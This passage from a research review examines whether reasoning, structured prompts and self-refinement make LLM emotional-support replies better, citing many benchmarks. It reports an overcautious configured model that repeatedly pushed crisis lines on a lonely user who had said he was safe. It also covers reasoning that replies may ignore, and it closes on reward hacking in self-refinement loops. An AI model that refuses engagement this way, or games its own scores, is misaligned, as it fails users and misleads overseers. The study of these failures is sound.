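Differences between successive models were sometimes much larger than the effect of thinking. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval −3.17 to −1.67) over 26 scenarios. The next-largest fall in 26 comparisons between successive models was 0.47. Because the researchers had picked out the largest of many changes, they also estimated how often chance alone would produce one this large somewhere in their data, and got 0.26%.

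The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32 because GPT-5 improved on others, such as recalling what the user had said earlier. A developer looking only at the average would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points.

In two of the conversations with the largest falls, GPT-5 noticed the user's distress but also gave unwanted advice. In one, a shop owner whose friend had betrayed a confidence said, "I don't need a huddle script right now." GPT-4.1 focused on the hurt and offered to keep listening. GPT-5 began with a perceptive paragraph about dignity, then gave three bulleted suggestions. In the other, a teacher waiting for an appointment about a lump asked only for reassurance. GPT-5 gave some, followed by coping scripts and breathing exercises. Huang and colleagues picked these examples because they were extreme, but a count of advice phrases, which needs no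 judge, shows a similar difference. GPT-5 gave unrequested advice in about 35% of its turns and GPT-4.1 in about 18%.

They suspect that developers pushed too hard for helpfulness in training, though they can't test this from outside the company. The comparison also has the same weakness as the ones they retracted. GPT-5 reasons by default in the version sold to developers, while GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, so thinking may have contributed to the fall. GPT-5 was not among the 11 models in the on/off test. The small change in GPT-5.4 makes a contribution from thinking less likely, but it's a different model.

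The researchers then added one instruction to the prompt, telling the model to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's advice restraint score rose by 3.46 points (interval 2.71 to 4.19) to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual 8.27. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5 could evidently refrain from giving advice, but didn't by default.

GPT-5's gain was smaller with the other judges, at 1.67 points with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5. Both intervals excluded zero. All three judges scored the instructed replies between 9.3 and 10. Sonnet 4.6 scored the ordinary replies at 5.91, while the other two scored them between 8.1 and 8.5. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends on how much a judge marks down a kind reply that ends with a list. The same may be true of the fall from GPT-4.1.

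Three models appear in both the thinking test and the instruction test, with Sonnet 4.6 as judge each time.

| Model | Change from switching thinking on | Change from the listening instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | +2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | +0.90 |

On this scale, the instruction raised scores more than thinking did for all three models, which isn't surprising because it told them to do almost exactly what the scale rewards. The instruction would be harmful if it stopped a model from answering someone who wanted help. Most scenarios in this test involved users who had signalled that they didn't want advice, so they couldn't reveal much of that harm.

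The instruction isn't a prompting scaffold, because the model does no intermediate work. But scaffold prompts often contain guidance as well, such as "understand the person before you advise". When a study compares a scaffold with direct prompting, any gain may come from that guidance rather than the extra steps, unless the baseline prompt contains the same guidance.

### Training with emotion rewards

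Thinking might help more if developers trained models to use it for emotional support. Wang and colleagues, at Tencent, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no special training in empathy. DeepSeek-V3 simulated a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimated how the reply would make the user feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation ended when the user's goal was met, after ten turns, or when the score fell to zero. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

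Wang and colleagues trained one variant to write its thoughts before each reply and another to reply directly. If the thinking variant left out its thoughts or put them in the wrong format, it got no reward. The researchers also compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Both make high-reward replies more likely, but GRPO compares each reply's reward with those of other replies the model wrote for the same prompt.

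| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Emotional support: final score | Ended at the top of the scale | Ended below 10 | Everyday chat: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the training itself, which raised the score by at least 48 points even without thinking. Thinking added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO.

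Thinking models also improved more in empathy and insight, while non-thinking models improved more in moving the user towards action. Huang and colleagues had first suspected the reverse, that reasoning leads models to give more advice. The non-thinking models tended to settle on safe, general phrases such as "I'm here for you". How a model learns to use its reasoning may depend on what its training rewarded.

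The variants also had different prompts. The thinking prompt included instructions to consider emotionally intelligent strategies and the logic and style of the reply. The other prompt instead included instructions to write brief, casual messages with interjections. These differences could explain some of the gap in empathy and insight.

The test also favoured the trained models, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. On emotional support, the best variant almost matched GPT-4o, at 79.2 against 79.9. In everyday chat, which its training scenarios didn't cover, it scored 62.1 against GPT-4o's 80.9. The small model had probably learned both how to support someone and how to please this simulated user.

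The results also don't predict what happens when someone switches thinking on in an ordinary chatbot. Wang and colleagues trained each variant to work in its own way, and their experiment suggests that thinking can help a model that has been trained to use it in emotional conversations. Huang and colleagues changed the setting on finished models, and their experiment suggests that thinking usually makes little difference to how much advice current models give.

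### Working out what someone else believes

A supportive reply often depends on theory of mind. For example, a bereaved user may write that everyone says they should be coping by now. To respond well, a model has to work out what the user believes other people think of them, which is a belief about a belief.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind tests. HiToM contains stories with deceptive characters and up to four layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks. ToMATO has questions about the mental states of people in a conversation, with at most two layers. ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states, including emotions, desires and intentions.

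Two of the reasoning models were Qwen3 models with thinking on, and two of the non-reasoning models were the same Qwen3 models with it off. Comparisons within these pairs aren't affected by differences between models.

| Test (share correct) | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 0.558 | 0.481 | 0.586 | 0.680 |
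| ToMATO | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| ToMBench | 0.674 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.775 |

Switching thinking on raised both models' scores on ToMBench and lowered them on ToMATO. On HiToM, it raised the larger model's score and lowered the smaller one's. In the GPT and DeepSeek families, reasoning models also scored higher than non-reasoning models on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. Both tests are relevant to sensitive conversations, ToMBench because it includes emotions and ToMATO because it uses dialogue, so the results don't favour having thinking on or off.

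Gong and colleagues also found that more thinking could lower accuracy. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. On ToMATO, effort made almost no difference. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking on HiToM after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 0.706, higher than with unrestricted thinking or none. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt also helped models that weren't in thinking mode, raising DeepSeek-V3's score, for example, from 0.665 to 0.723. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of reasoning works best, and that the right amount depends on the model and the task.

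Some of the failures may have a simpler cause. The researchers limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens where they could, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated at that length. If the limit included the reasoning, the model may have run out of tokens before it could answer. Forcing it to stop reasoning earlier and answer would then raise the score even if long reasoning did no harm in itself.

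Reasoning models also did much better on HiToM when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, apparently because the models had been checking which option looked likeliest instead of working through the story. People don't give a chatbot answer options in conversation, so this weakness may matter less there. But understanding someone's beliefs is only part of supporting them. GPT-5, for example, still gave the list even though it understood the shop owner well enough.

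### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI has used reasoning models in sensitive conversations mainly for safety. In September 2025, it announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models for each conversation. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It had trained them with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the written guidelines and reasons about them before it replies.

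The argument is plausible because guidelines give the model something definite to check as it reasons. If the bereaved user writes "I just want to be with her", the model can consider whether this refers to suicide and what the guidelines require if it might. Chain-of-thought helped with official advice on preventive care for much the same reason.

By the end of September, OpenAI was testing a broader version. In a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI had first announced a safeguard for acute distress, which covers far fewer conversations.

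Many users objected to the routing. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that people couldn't turn it off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose their own model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, though other users and experts welcomed the safety features. Users who preferred GPT-4o often described GPT-5 as cold or distant. The Decoder also reported that some neurodivergent people and people under stress said they were getting overly cautious replies to neutral statements.

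We can't conclude from these complaints that thinking made the replies colder. A user who was switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 got a different model with a different tone and stricter rules, perhaps mid-conversation. At least one of the models that users identified behind the router appeared to be a safety version of GPT-5's chat model. People who complain in public also aren't a representative sample. Still, the complaints do show that some users can experience a safety measure as a loss of support, which tests of rule-following wouldn't detect.

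OpenAI switched to the faster GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025, when it updated that model with guidance from mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on questions involving acute distress. The new route applied if the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. Later that month, OpenAI reported that the update had cut the share of replies rated unsatisfactory by 65–80%. The raters included clinicians.

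In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default model. Storyboard18 noted that this also removed the special routing for conversations that showed signs of distress. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant could now handle such conversations. According to The Decoder, in OpenAI's own tests the model matched or beat the reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

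GPT-4o, the model many of the objectors wanted to keep, has been unavailable in ChatGPT since February 2026. Paying users can now set how much GPT-5.6 Sol thinks before answering, and free users of a smaller model have a "Think" button. OpenAI says that more effort should feel like the same model taking extra time, with no change in tone or style. If this works as intended, it would remove one source of the complaints about routing.

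If OpenAI's tests are right, training a fast model on sensitive conversations achieved what the company had first wanted from thinking, with faster replies. The tests don't show that thinking was useless, because they compared two differently trained versions of GPT-5, and Instant had received new training. They also come from OpenAI, which saved money and time by making the change.

### Following safety rules and feeling supported

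OpenAI's benchmarks mainly measure whether a reply avoids harm and follows the company's guidelines. A reply can pass and still leave the person feeling unheard. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-5's score for advice restraint fell sharply, while the leading models as a group scored close to the maximum for safety.

One of Huang and colleagues' test conversations shows how a model can fail by applying a safety rule without judgement. They had deliberately set up the model to respond only by declining and referring people elsewhere. The simulated user, Harold, is a retired widower who hasn't spoken to anyone for two days. He says the house is quiet and that he isn't looking for anybody to fix it. The model told him three times to see a professional, and gave him a crisis line number twice more after he had said he wasn't going to hurt himself. He replied that "the machine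 hands me a pamphlet". The judge gave the conversation a very low score even for safety calibration, because that scale also requires a model to respond to the person's feelings.

In the same scenario, GPT-5.4 Pro asked Harold about his wife and the radio she used to have on. By the third turn, he was describing how she always came in too early on the chorus. The model didn't give advice or refer him anywhere, and neither was needed because there was no sign of danger.

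The opposite mistake, a warm reply that misses a hint of suicide, would be worse. Thinking could help a model tell loneliness from danger, and OpenAI's original reason for routing was similar. But the experiments with thinking on and off measured whether models held back advice and how they answered test questions, and OpenAI's comparisons measured safety. To find out whether thinking helps a model both comfort people and notice danger, researchers would have to give people replies from one model with thinking on and off, ask whether they felt supported, and have clinicians check the same replies for missed risk.

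## Reasoning steps written for emotional support

Structured emotional reasoning sets the model's reasoning steps in advance, whereas a prompt with only "think step by step" doesn't specify what to think about.

Most designs take their steps from psychology. Steps that suit a human supporter may add little to a current chatbot, whose replies are already supportive without them.

### Steps from four psychotherapies

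In *Chain of Empathy*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote four prompts for GPT-3.5, each based on one kind of psychotherapy. (They are not the team that tested perspective-taking.) Each prompt has the model pick out any word that expresses the person's emotion, then consider what in the person or the situation may have led to it. The prompts differ in what the model looks for.

| Therapy | What the model reasons about | Goal |
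|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Negative thought patterns | Seeing the situation differently |
| Dialectical behaviour therapy | Emotions the person struggles to control | Regulating those emotions |
| Person-centred therapy | The person's awareness of themselves | Self-understanding |
| Reality therapy | The cause of the person's dissatisfaction | Coping with the problem |

For the bereaved user who can't open the door of their mother's flat, the first prompt would probably lead the model to focus on the user's belief that they should be coping by now, while the last would probably lead it to focus on the brother's deadline.

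The model replied to Reddit posts by people seeking help and named the best of three strategies for each post: reacting emotionally, exploring the person's experience or interpreting it. The model chose the same strategy as a real Reddit user 34.0% of the time without reasoning and 31.9% to 33.6% of the time with it. The three strategies were almost equally common in the sample, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

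With the steps, the model used a wider range of strategies but was no better overall at matching them to the posts. Without them, it chose exploration for most posts and never correctly chose interpretation. With the CBT steps, it chose interpretation for 26% of the posts that a person had answered that way. With the dialectical steps, it chose an emotional reaction for 37% of the posts that a person had answered with one, up from 19%.

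Matching a Reddit user's reply may be the wrong goal. One person wrote about a violent fight between her parents, and the human reply was "Everything is wrong with people." With the dialectical steps, the model wrote that it was sorry she had witnessed the fight, told her it wasn't her fault and asked how it could support her. Most people would surely prefer the model's reply, but Lee and colleagues collected no user ratings.

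### Emotional Chain-of-Thought and its guidelines

Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Emotional Generation Capability of Large Language Models via Emotional Chain-of-Thought*, based their method, ECoT, on the psychologist Daniel Goleman's theory of emotional intelligence. The model works through five steps:

1. Describe the conversation.
2. Identify the other person's emotions and explain them.
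3. Identify the emotions of the speaker whose part the model is playing, and explain them.
4. Think about how to reply with empathy.
5. Consider how the reply might affect the other person.

The model then writes a reply of at most 30 words. The third step is odd for a chatbot, which replies as itself rather than on behalf of a person in the conversation. In a published example from ESConv, the model wrote that the speaker seemed "empathetic, supportive, and encouraging", so the step may mainly set a tone.

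The prompt also instructs the model to follow the other person's point of view, show sympathy, avoid implying negative emotions towards anyone, and offer encouragement, comfort and support.

GPT-3.5 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria: relevance, absence of negative emotion, presence of positive emotion, and a good effect on the conversation. On 400 ESConv samples, ECoT raised the total score for Llama 2 13B from 24.47 to 36.52 out of 40, and for GPT-4 from 33.48 to 36.70. The human replies in the dataset scored 30.32.

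These gains are partly circular. The criterion about negative emotion repeats one of the guidelines almost word for word, so the judge was rewarding the model for following its prompt. Another criterion lists advice as a positive feature of a reply, so three suggestions that the bereaved user hadn't asked for could raise the score.

Li and colleagues also tested the guidelines and the steps separately on GPT-4.

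| Gain over plain GPT-4 (out of 40) | Guidelines only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | +2.58 | +1.29 | +3.22 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | +2.80 | +2.62 | +3.54 |
| DailyDialog (everyday chat) | +0.19 | +2.16 | +2.39 |

On ESConv, the guidelines alone produced 80% of the full gain, and adding the steps raised the score by another 0.64 points. In everyday chat, almost all of the gain came from the steps. The ESConv result resembles the effect of the instruction to listen, which increased advice restraint without any intermediate steps. If a developer tells a model what good support looks like, reasoning steps may add little.

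The paper's human evaluation doesn't show whether people prefer ECoT. Three volunteers with master's degrees in psychology scored 200 of GPT-4's outputs, but all of them used ECoT, so the volunteers had no outputs without it for comparison. Half were news headlines and image captions, and none came from ESConv. On DailyDialog, the judge's average score was between 2.9 and 5.8 points higher than each volunteer's, a larger difference than ECoT's 2.39-point gain in the judge's scores on that dataset.

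### Labels inside the reply

ECoT finishes its reasoning before the first word of the reply. In Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought (CoCT), Gu and colleagues instead have the model write a short label, the text that goes with it, then the next label. If x is the conversation so far, c a label and s the text that follows it, the model draws them in this order:

p(c₁ | x) · p(s₁ | x, c₁) · p(c₂ | x, c₁, s₁) · p(s₂ | x, c₁, s₁, c₂) …

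The prompt lists the labels the model may use, which for emotional support are the emotions and the eight support strategies from ESConv. With the bereaved user, the model might write the label "reflection of feelings" followed by a sentence about how hard it is to stand at that door, then the label "question" followed by a question about what they are most afraid of finding. A developer can remove the labels before the user sees the reply. The method needs only one model call and adds few tokens.

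A reply that combines several moves can reach advice too early. On ESConv, CoCT's labels tended to go from exploring the problem to comforting to action. Gu and colleagues see this as a strength because it follows the order of the ESConv framework. But human supporters spread those stages over a conversation of about 30 messages, while CoCT can go through all three in one reply.

The paper includes a similar example of a bad reply. A user wanted to find validation outside their job but added that "validation doesn't pay the bills". The model reflected the user's feelings, asked what validation meant to them and suggested exploring hobbies, but didn't mention money.

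### Five prompts on three models

Gu and colleagues compared CoCT with direct prompting, two kinds of refinement and a version of ECoT. Direct-refine is the cheaper kind, which stays within a single response. The four interns' satisfaction score is the average of four qualities, each scored from 1 to 5:

- **Acceptance:** how unlikely the reply is to provoke emotional resistance.
- **Effectiveness:** how well it soothes the person and offers practical support.
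- **Sensitivity:** how accurately it grasps the person's state.
- **Strategy fit:** how closely it follows the predicted support strategy.

The human scores cover ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues together, while the BLEU-2 scores below are for ESConv only.

| Model and prompt | BLEU-2 | Acceptance | Effectiveness | Sensitivity | Strategy fit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies in the datasets | – | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.30 |
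| Llama 3 8B, direct | 3.47 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct-refine | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-refine | 3.34 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, ECoT | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoCT | 4.75 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 3.06 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct-refine | 2.54 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 3.03 |
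| Llama 3 70B, self-refine | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, ECoT | 1.85 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, CoCT | 4.30 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o, direct-refine | 4.19 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o, self-refine | 5.40 | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o, ECoT | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
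| GPT-4o, CoCT | 4.62 | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.82 |

Changes in BLEU-2 often don't match changes in the human ratings. With the 8B model, ECoT lowered BLEU-2 from 3.47 to 3.16 but raised satisfaction from 2.60 to 2.83. With the 70B model, it cut BLEU-2 by 40%, but satisfaction hardly changed. With GPT-4o, self-refine had the highest BLEU-2 score in the table, 5.40, but satisfaction rose only from 3.50 to 3.60, and acceptance fell from 3.67 to 3.50. ROUGE-L, another overlap metric, fell from 13.21 to 12.70 for the same replies, even though BLEU-2 rose.

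The exception is CoCT, which raised both BLEU-2 and satisfaction on all three models and had the highest satisfaction score on each. Its biggest gain was in effectiveness for the 8B model (0.80 points) and GPT-4o (0.54), and in acceptance for the 70B model (0.66).

The strategy-fit score may make the other scaffolds look better than they are. A plain reply has no predicted strategy, and it is unclear from the scoring criteria what raters should compare the reply with. Without this score, plain GPT-4o averages 3.60, the same as both refinement methods and slightly above ECoT at 3.53. Only CoCT is clearly ahead, at 3.80. All four scaffolds also lowered GPT-4o's acceptance score. The 8B model still scores higher with every scaffold when strategy fit is left out, which suggests that weaker models have more to gain.

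All these differences rest on very little data. Gu and colleagues don't report significance tests, agreement between the interns, or how many replies were rated. The decimals suggest about ten replies per method. The plain 8B model's four scores are all multiples of one tenth, and CoCT's four scores on the 70B model are all multiples of one eleventh, rounded to two places. Averages over a hundred replies would almost never come out that way. With ten replies, scoring one of them two points lower would reduce an average by 0.2, which is more than the fall in GPT-4o's acceptance score under self-refine. The interns may not have scored the same replies for each method, because the fractions differ. CoCT's four scores on GPT-4o also average 3.78, not the printed 3.82.

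The researchers also had an interest in the result because CoCT is their own method. They tested a simplified ECoT in which the model names the person's emotion and then picks a strategy. This version apparently left out the guidelines that had produced most of Li and colleagues' gain on ESConv. In a separate comparison, they told a GPT-4o judge to give the most weight to how well a reply followed its strategy, which favours a method that writes strategies into the reply.

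The researchers then removed parts of CoCT from the 8B model's prompt. Satisfaction fell from 3.08 to 2.80 without the strategy labels, but only to 3.00 without the emotion labels. Deciding what kind of sentence to write next may help more than naming a feeling, though the same doubts about sample size apply.

### Training the steps into a model

A prompted model has to follow unfamiliar steps from instructions alone, whereas training can teach it to follow them by default. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B. The steps come from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people judge events against their needs and their ability to cope. The model lists the facts and the user's needs, infers how the user judges the situation, names the emotion and chooses a strategy.

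In simulated conversations based on EmpatheticDialogues, the model scored 3.84 for empathic appropriateness without the steps, 4.10 when prompted to use them and 4.92 after training. The training also rewarded the model for how its replies were likely to affect the user, so learning the steps may not explain all of the rise from 4.10 to 4.92.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer long Chinese posts about personal problems and had people rank the replies. The model was trained to work through four steps: the emotions and their context, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from a reply, and a response strategy. The third step could help the model avoid giving unwanted advice, because it has to decide whether the person wants validation, understanding or advice.

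The model first learned the format from 200 examples, then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = r_format + r_answer

A program gives an answer one point if it contains all the required parts. A separate model, trained to tell counsellors' answers from poor ones, gives another point if the answer is close enough in meaning to the post.

Twenty members of the public, aged 15 to 60, ranked anonymous replies from six models to 100 sampled posts. On the researchers' own dataset, Empathy-R1 came first 44.3% of the time. The untrained Qwen3-8B came first 16.3% of the time with its thinking mode off and 11.4% with it on. Empathy-R1's rate was about 2.7 times the closest competitor's, not nearly four times as the paper's conclusion states. Its lead was smaller on an older dataset, PsyQA, where it came first 37.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 came first 28.0%.

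Lay readers clearly liked these replies, but the rankings don't show that the four steps were the reason. Yao and colleagues also trained a version without the steps, but compared it with the full model only on automatic metrics. BLEU-1 was 0.253 before training, 0.296 after training without the steps and 0.314 after training with them, so training without the steps achieved about 70% of the full model's improvement on this metric. ROUGE-L fell from 0.117 before training to 0.045 in the full model, even though BLEU-1 rose and people preferred the full model's replies.

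The ablation in *IntentionESC* (Zhang, Wang and Jin, 2025) is more useful because people ranked versions of the same model with and without the steps. The method adds the supporter's intention, which is the reason for a particular move. The model first describes the person's problem, feelings and needs, and the relationship between the two speakers. It then states an intention, such as giving hope or getting information, chooses a strategy that serves it, and replies. The 12 intentions come from a list developed for therapists.

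The team used GPT-4 to add reasoning to ESConv, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Three professional annotators ranked five versions for empathy and informativeness on 30 cases, and for overall support in 20 conversations with a simulated user. Lower numbers are better in these rankings. The version without reasoning still chose a strategy before replying.

| Training data | Empathy | Informativeness | Overall support |
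|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and reply only | 2.724 | 3.092 | 3.117 |
| Emotional state added | 3.310 | 3.264 | 2.867 |
| Intention added | 3.034 | 2.977 | 3.483 |
| Both added | 3.287 | 3.299 | 2.917 |
| Both added, plus examples without reasoning | 2.598 | 2.368 | 2.633 |

Training on the full reasoning made single replies less empathetic and less informative. The researchers suspect that the long reasoning kept the model from learning the reply, which comes at the end of each example. They then added examples containing only a strategy and a reply, and the resulting model ranked best on all three measures. But it had also seen more examples, so part of the improvement may come from extra practice at writing replies.

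The annotators often disagreed about whole conversations. Their agreement was 0.17 on overall support and 0.50 on empathy, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The finding that full reasoning hurt single replies is therefore better supported than the findings about whole conversations.

Two designs from 2026 also train on a mix of examples with and without full reasoning. *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to summarise the situation, name the emotion, choose a strategy and decide how to carry it out. Only about 5,000 selected examples included the strategy reasoning, so that the model would use it only in conversations that need it. EmoLLM's training examples marked whether a turn needed explicit reasoning, and its reward penalised overthinking.

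### Reasoning between stretches of speech

In a spoken conversation, a model that reasons before replying leaves the user waiting in silence. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy*, proposed a model called ReEmpathy that alternates short pieces of speech with unspoken text about how empathic the reply is. The model can write this text while the user is still listening, and the text can influence what it says next.

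The team trained GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese speech model, in several ways on the same collection of spoken dialogues. Their own scoring model, EmpathyEval, rated replies from 1 to 5 for meeting the person's needs, using appropriate wording, understanding emotion and giving emotional support. GPT-4 also rated transcripts of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Version of GLM-4-Voice | EmpathyEval average | GPT-4 rating |
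|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.789 | 3.616 |
| Plain fine-tuning on example replies | 2.956 | 3.734 |
| Chain-of-thought before speaking | 2.907 | 3.726 |
| Alternating speech and reflection | 2.963 | 3.818 |
| Alternating model, reflection switched off | 2.939 | 3.726 |

Chain-of-thought before speaking did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Alternating reflection did best, but it beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.008 points on EmpathyEval, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Its lead in GPT-4's ratings was larger, at 0.084 points. The researchers did not have people rate the replies.

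EmpathyEval is a reasonable but limited substitute for human listeners. The researchers built it on the audio model Qwen3-Omni and trained it on 18,000 Mandarin dialogues that GPT-4 had written and rated. On 300 dialogues rated by three professional annotators, its overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the Qwen model before this training. Its typical error was about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. ReEmpathy also learned its reflections from assessments that EmpathyEval wrote, so it may have learned to produce replies that score well on EmpathyEval in particular.

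The chain-of-thought version may also have been at a disadvantage because EmpathyEval's assessments are written about a finished reply. If Jia and colleagues moved them to the front, the model was trained to assess a reply before writing it. Alternating reasoning and speech avoids most of this problem, because there is already some speech to assess. Shortening the pieces from length 39 to 21 raised the EmpathyEval average from 2.957 to 2.966, but shortening them to 9 lowered it to 2.931, probably because such short pieces broke up the context.

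### Whether the reply follows the reasoning

All these designs assume that the reasoning shapes the reply. The model can draw on its reasoning when it replies, but it can also ignore it, for example by writing "hold back advice" and then giving three suggestions.

Zhang, Wang and Jin checked for this in 100 of their model's outputs. The intentions, the strategies and the descriptions of the person's state scored fairly well, but the replies scored lower because some did not carry out the chosen strategy. In one published example, the problem came earlier in the chain. A user was upset that their mother kept asking for money after they had given her about $10,000 for a house. The model's output said that the user needed validation, but its stated intention was to learn about the mother's finances. The reply offered brief sympathy and asked what the user knew about her finances.

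The way developers produce training examples may contribute. For Empathy-R1, DeepSeek-R1 received a post and a finished human answer and wrote reasoning to connect them. For *IntentionESC*, GPT-4 inferred the intention behind a supporter's existing reply. In both cases, the reasoning explains a decision someone had already made. A model can still learn from such examples which reasons go with which replies. But Empathy-R1's reward did not reinforce this, because it scored the format and the answer separately and did not check whether the reasoning matched the answer.

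Some evidence suggests that the intermediate text affects the reply. Satisfaction fell when Gu and colleagues removed CoCT's strategy labels, and ReEmpathy's scores fell when Jia and colleagues switched off its reflections. Both methods keep the reasoning close to the words it is meant to guide, which may help. However, the first result is based on only a few ratings, and the second on small differences between automatic scores.

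A more direct test would be to change only the reasoning. A researcher could replace "the user wants to be heard" with "the user wants a plan" and see whether the reply to the bereaved user changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning isn't affecting the reply. This matters for safety as well as warmth, because a developer who reads "possible reference to suicide" in the reasoning can't assume that the reply addressed it.

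## Self-refinement of a draft reply

In self-refinement, a model can criticize particular wording in its draft, such as three suggestions that a bereaved user didn't ask for. A model that reasons before replying has to plan the reply without a draft to check. But in self-refinement the same model writes both the draft and the criticism, so it may not flag the unwanted suggestions.

### The loop and the single pass

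Let M be the model, x the user's message, y a version of the reply and f the feedback on that version. Each step has its own prompt.

1. Draft: y₀ = M(draft prompt, x)
2. Feedback: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
3. Stop if the feedback finds nothing left to change, and send yₜ as it is.
4. Otherwise rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewrite prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ). Go back to step 2 with the new version, unless the loop has reached its limit of rounds.

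At each rewrite, the model sees all the earlier versions and the feedback on them, which should keep it from repeating a mistake.

A stopping rule is much harder to write for a condolence than for a computer program, which either passes its tests or doesn't. Suppose the first round of feedback removes the suggestions from the reply to the bereaved user and leaves an acknowledgement and one question. The loop could end there, but a model that has to write feedback will usually suggest another change. It might suggest more warmth in the second round and a mention of the brother in the third, until the reply is longer than the user's message.

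In one-pass refinement, the model drafts a reply, criticises it and rewrites it once, with no stopping rule. *MATE* (2025), a study of empathy in long conversations between people and GPT-4o, uses this method for each message. The model criticises its draft against fixed criteria and rewrites it before the participant sees anything. The protocol has 33 exchanges per participant, so one pass at every turn would take 99 calls if each step were a separate call. A loop of four rounds could take 297.

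Developers can also change who writes the feedback. In *MindTailor* (2026), several model instances acting as counsellors criticise the draft, and another instance reduces their comments to a few priorities before each rewrite. Some studies use the term self-refinement even when the model gets no feedback, only an instruction to improve the reply.

Much of the interest in the method comes from a 2023 study by Madaan and colleagues, in which judges strongly preferred refined replies to first drafts in ordinary dialogue. The judges were the researchers themselves, who didn't know which replies were which, and GPT-4, used in place of a human judge. GPT-4 may favour its own revisions because they reflect the same model's preferences, and the conversations weren't about grief or distress.

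### How a loop can raise its own score

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can give its own rewrites higher scores when people don't. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers usually see it in training, which uses the score to update the model's parameters. Self-refinement doesn't change the parameters, but the model still rewrites its text to score well with a judge.

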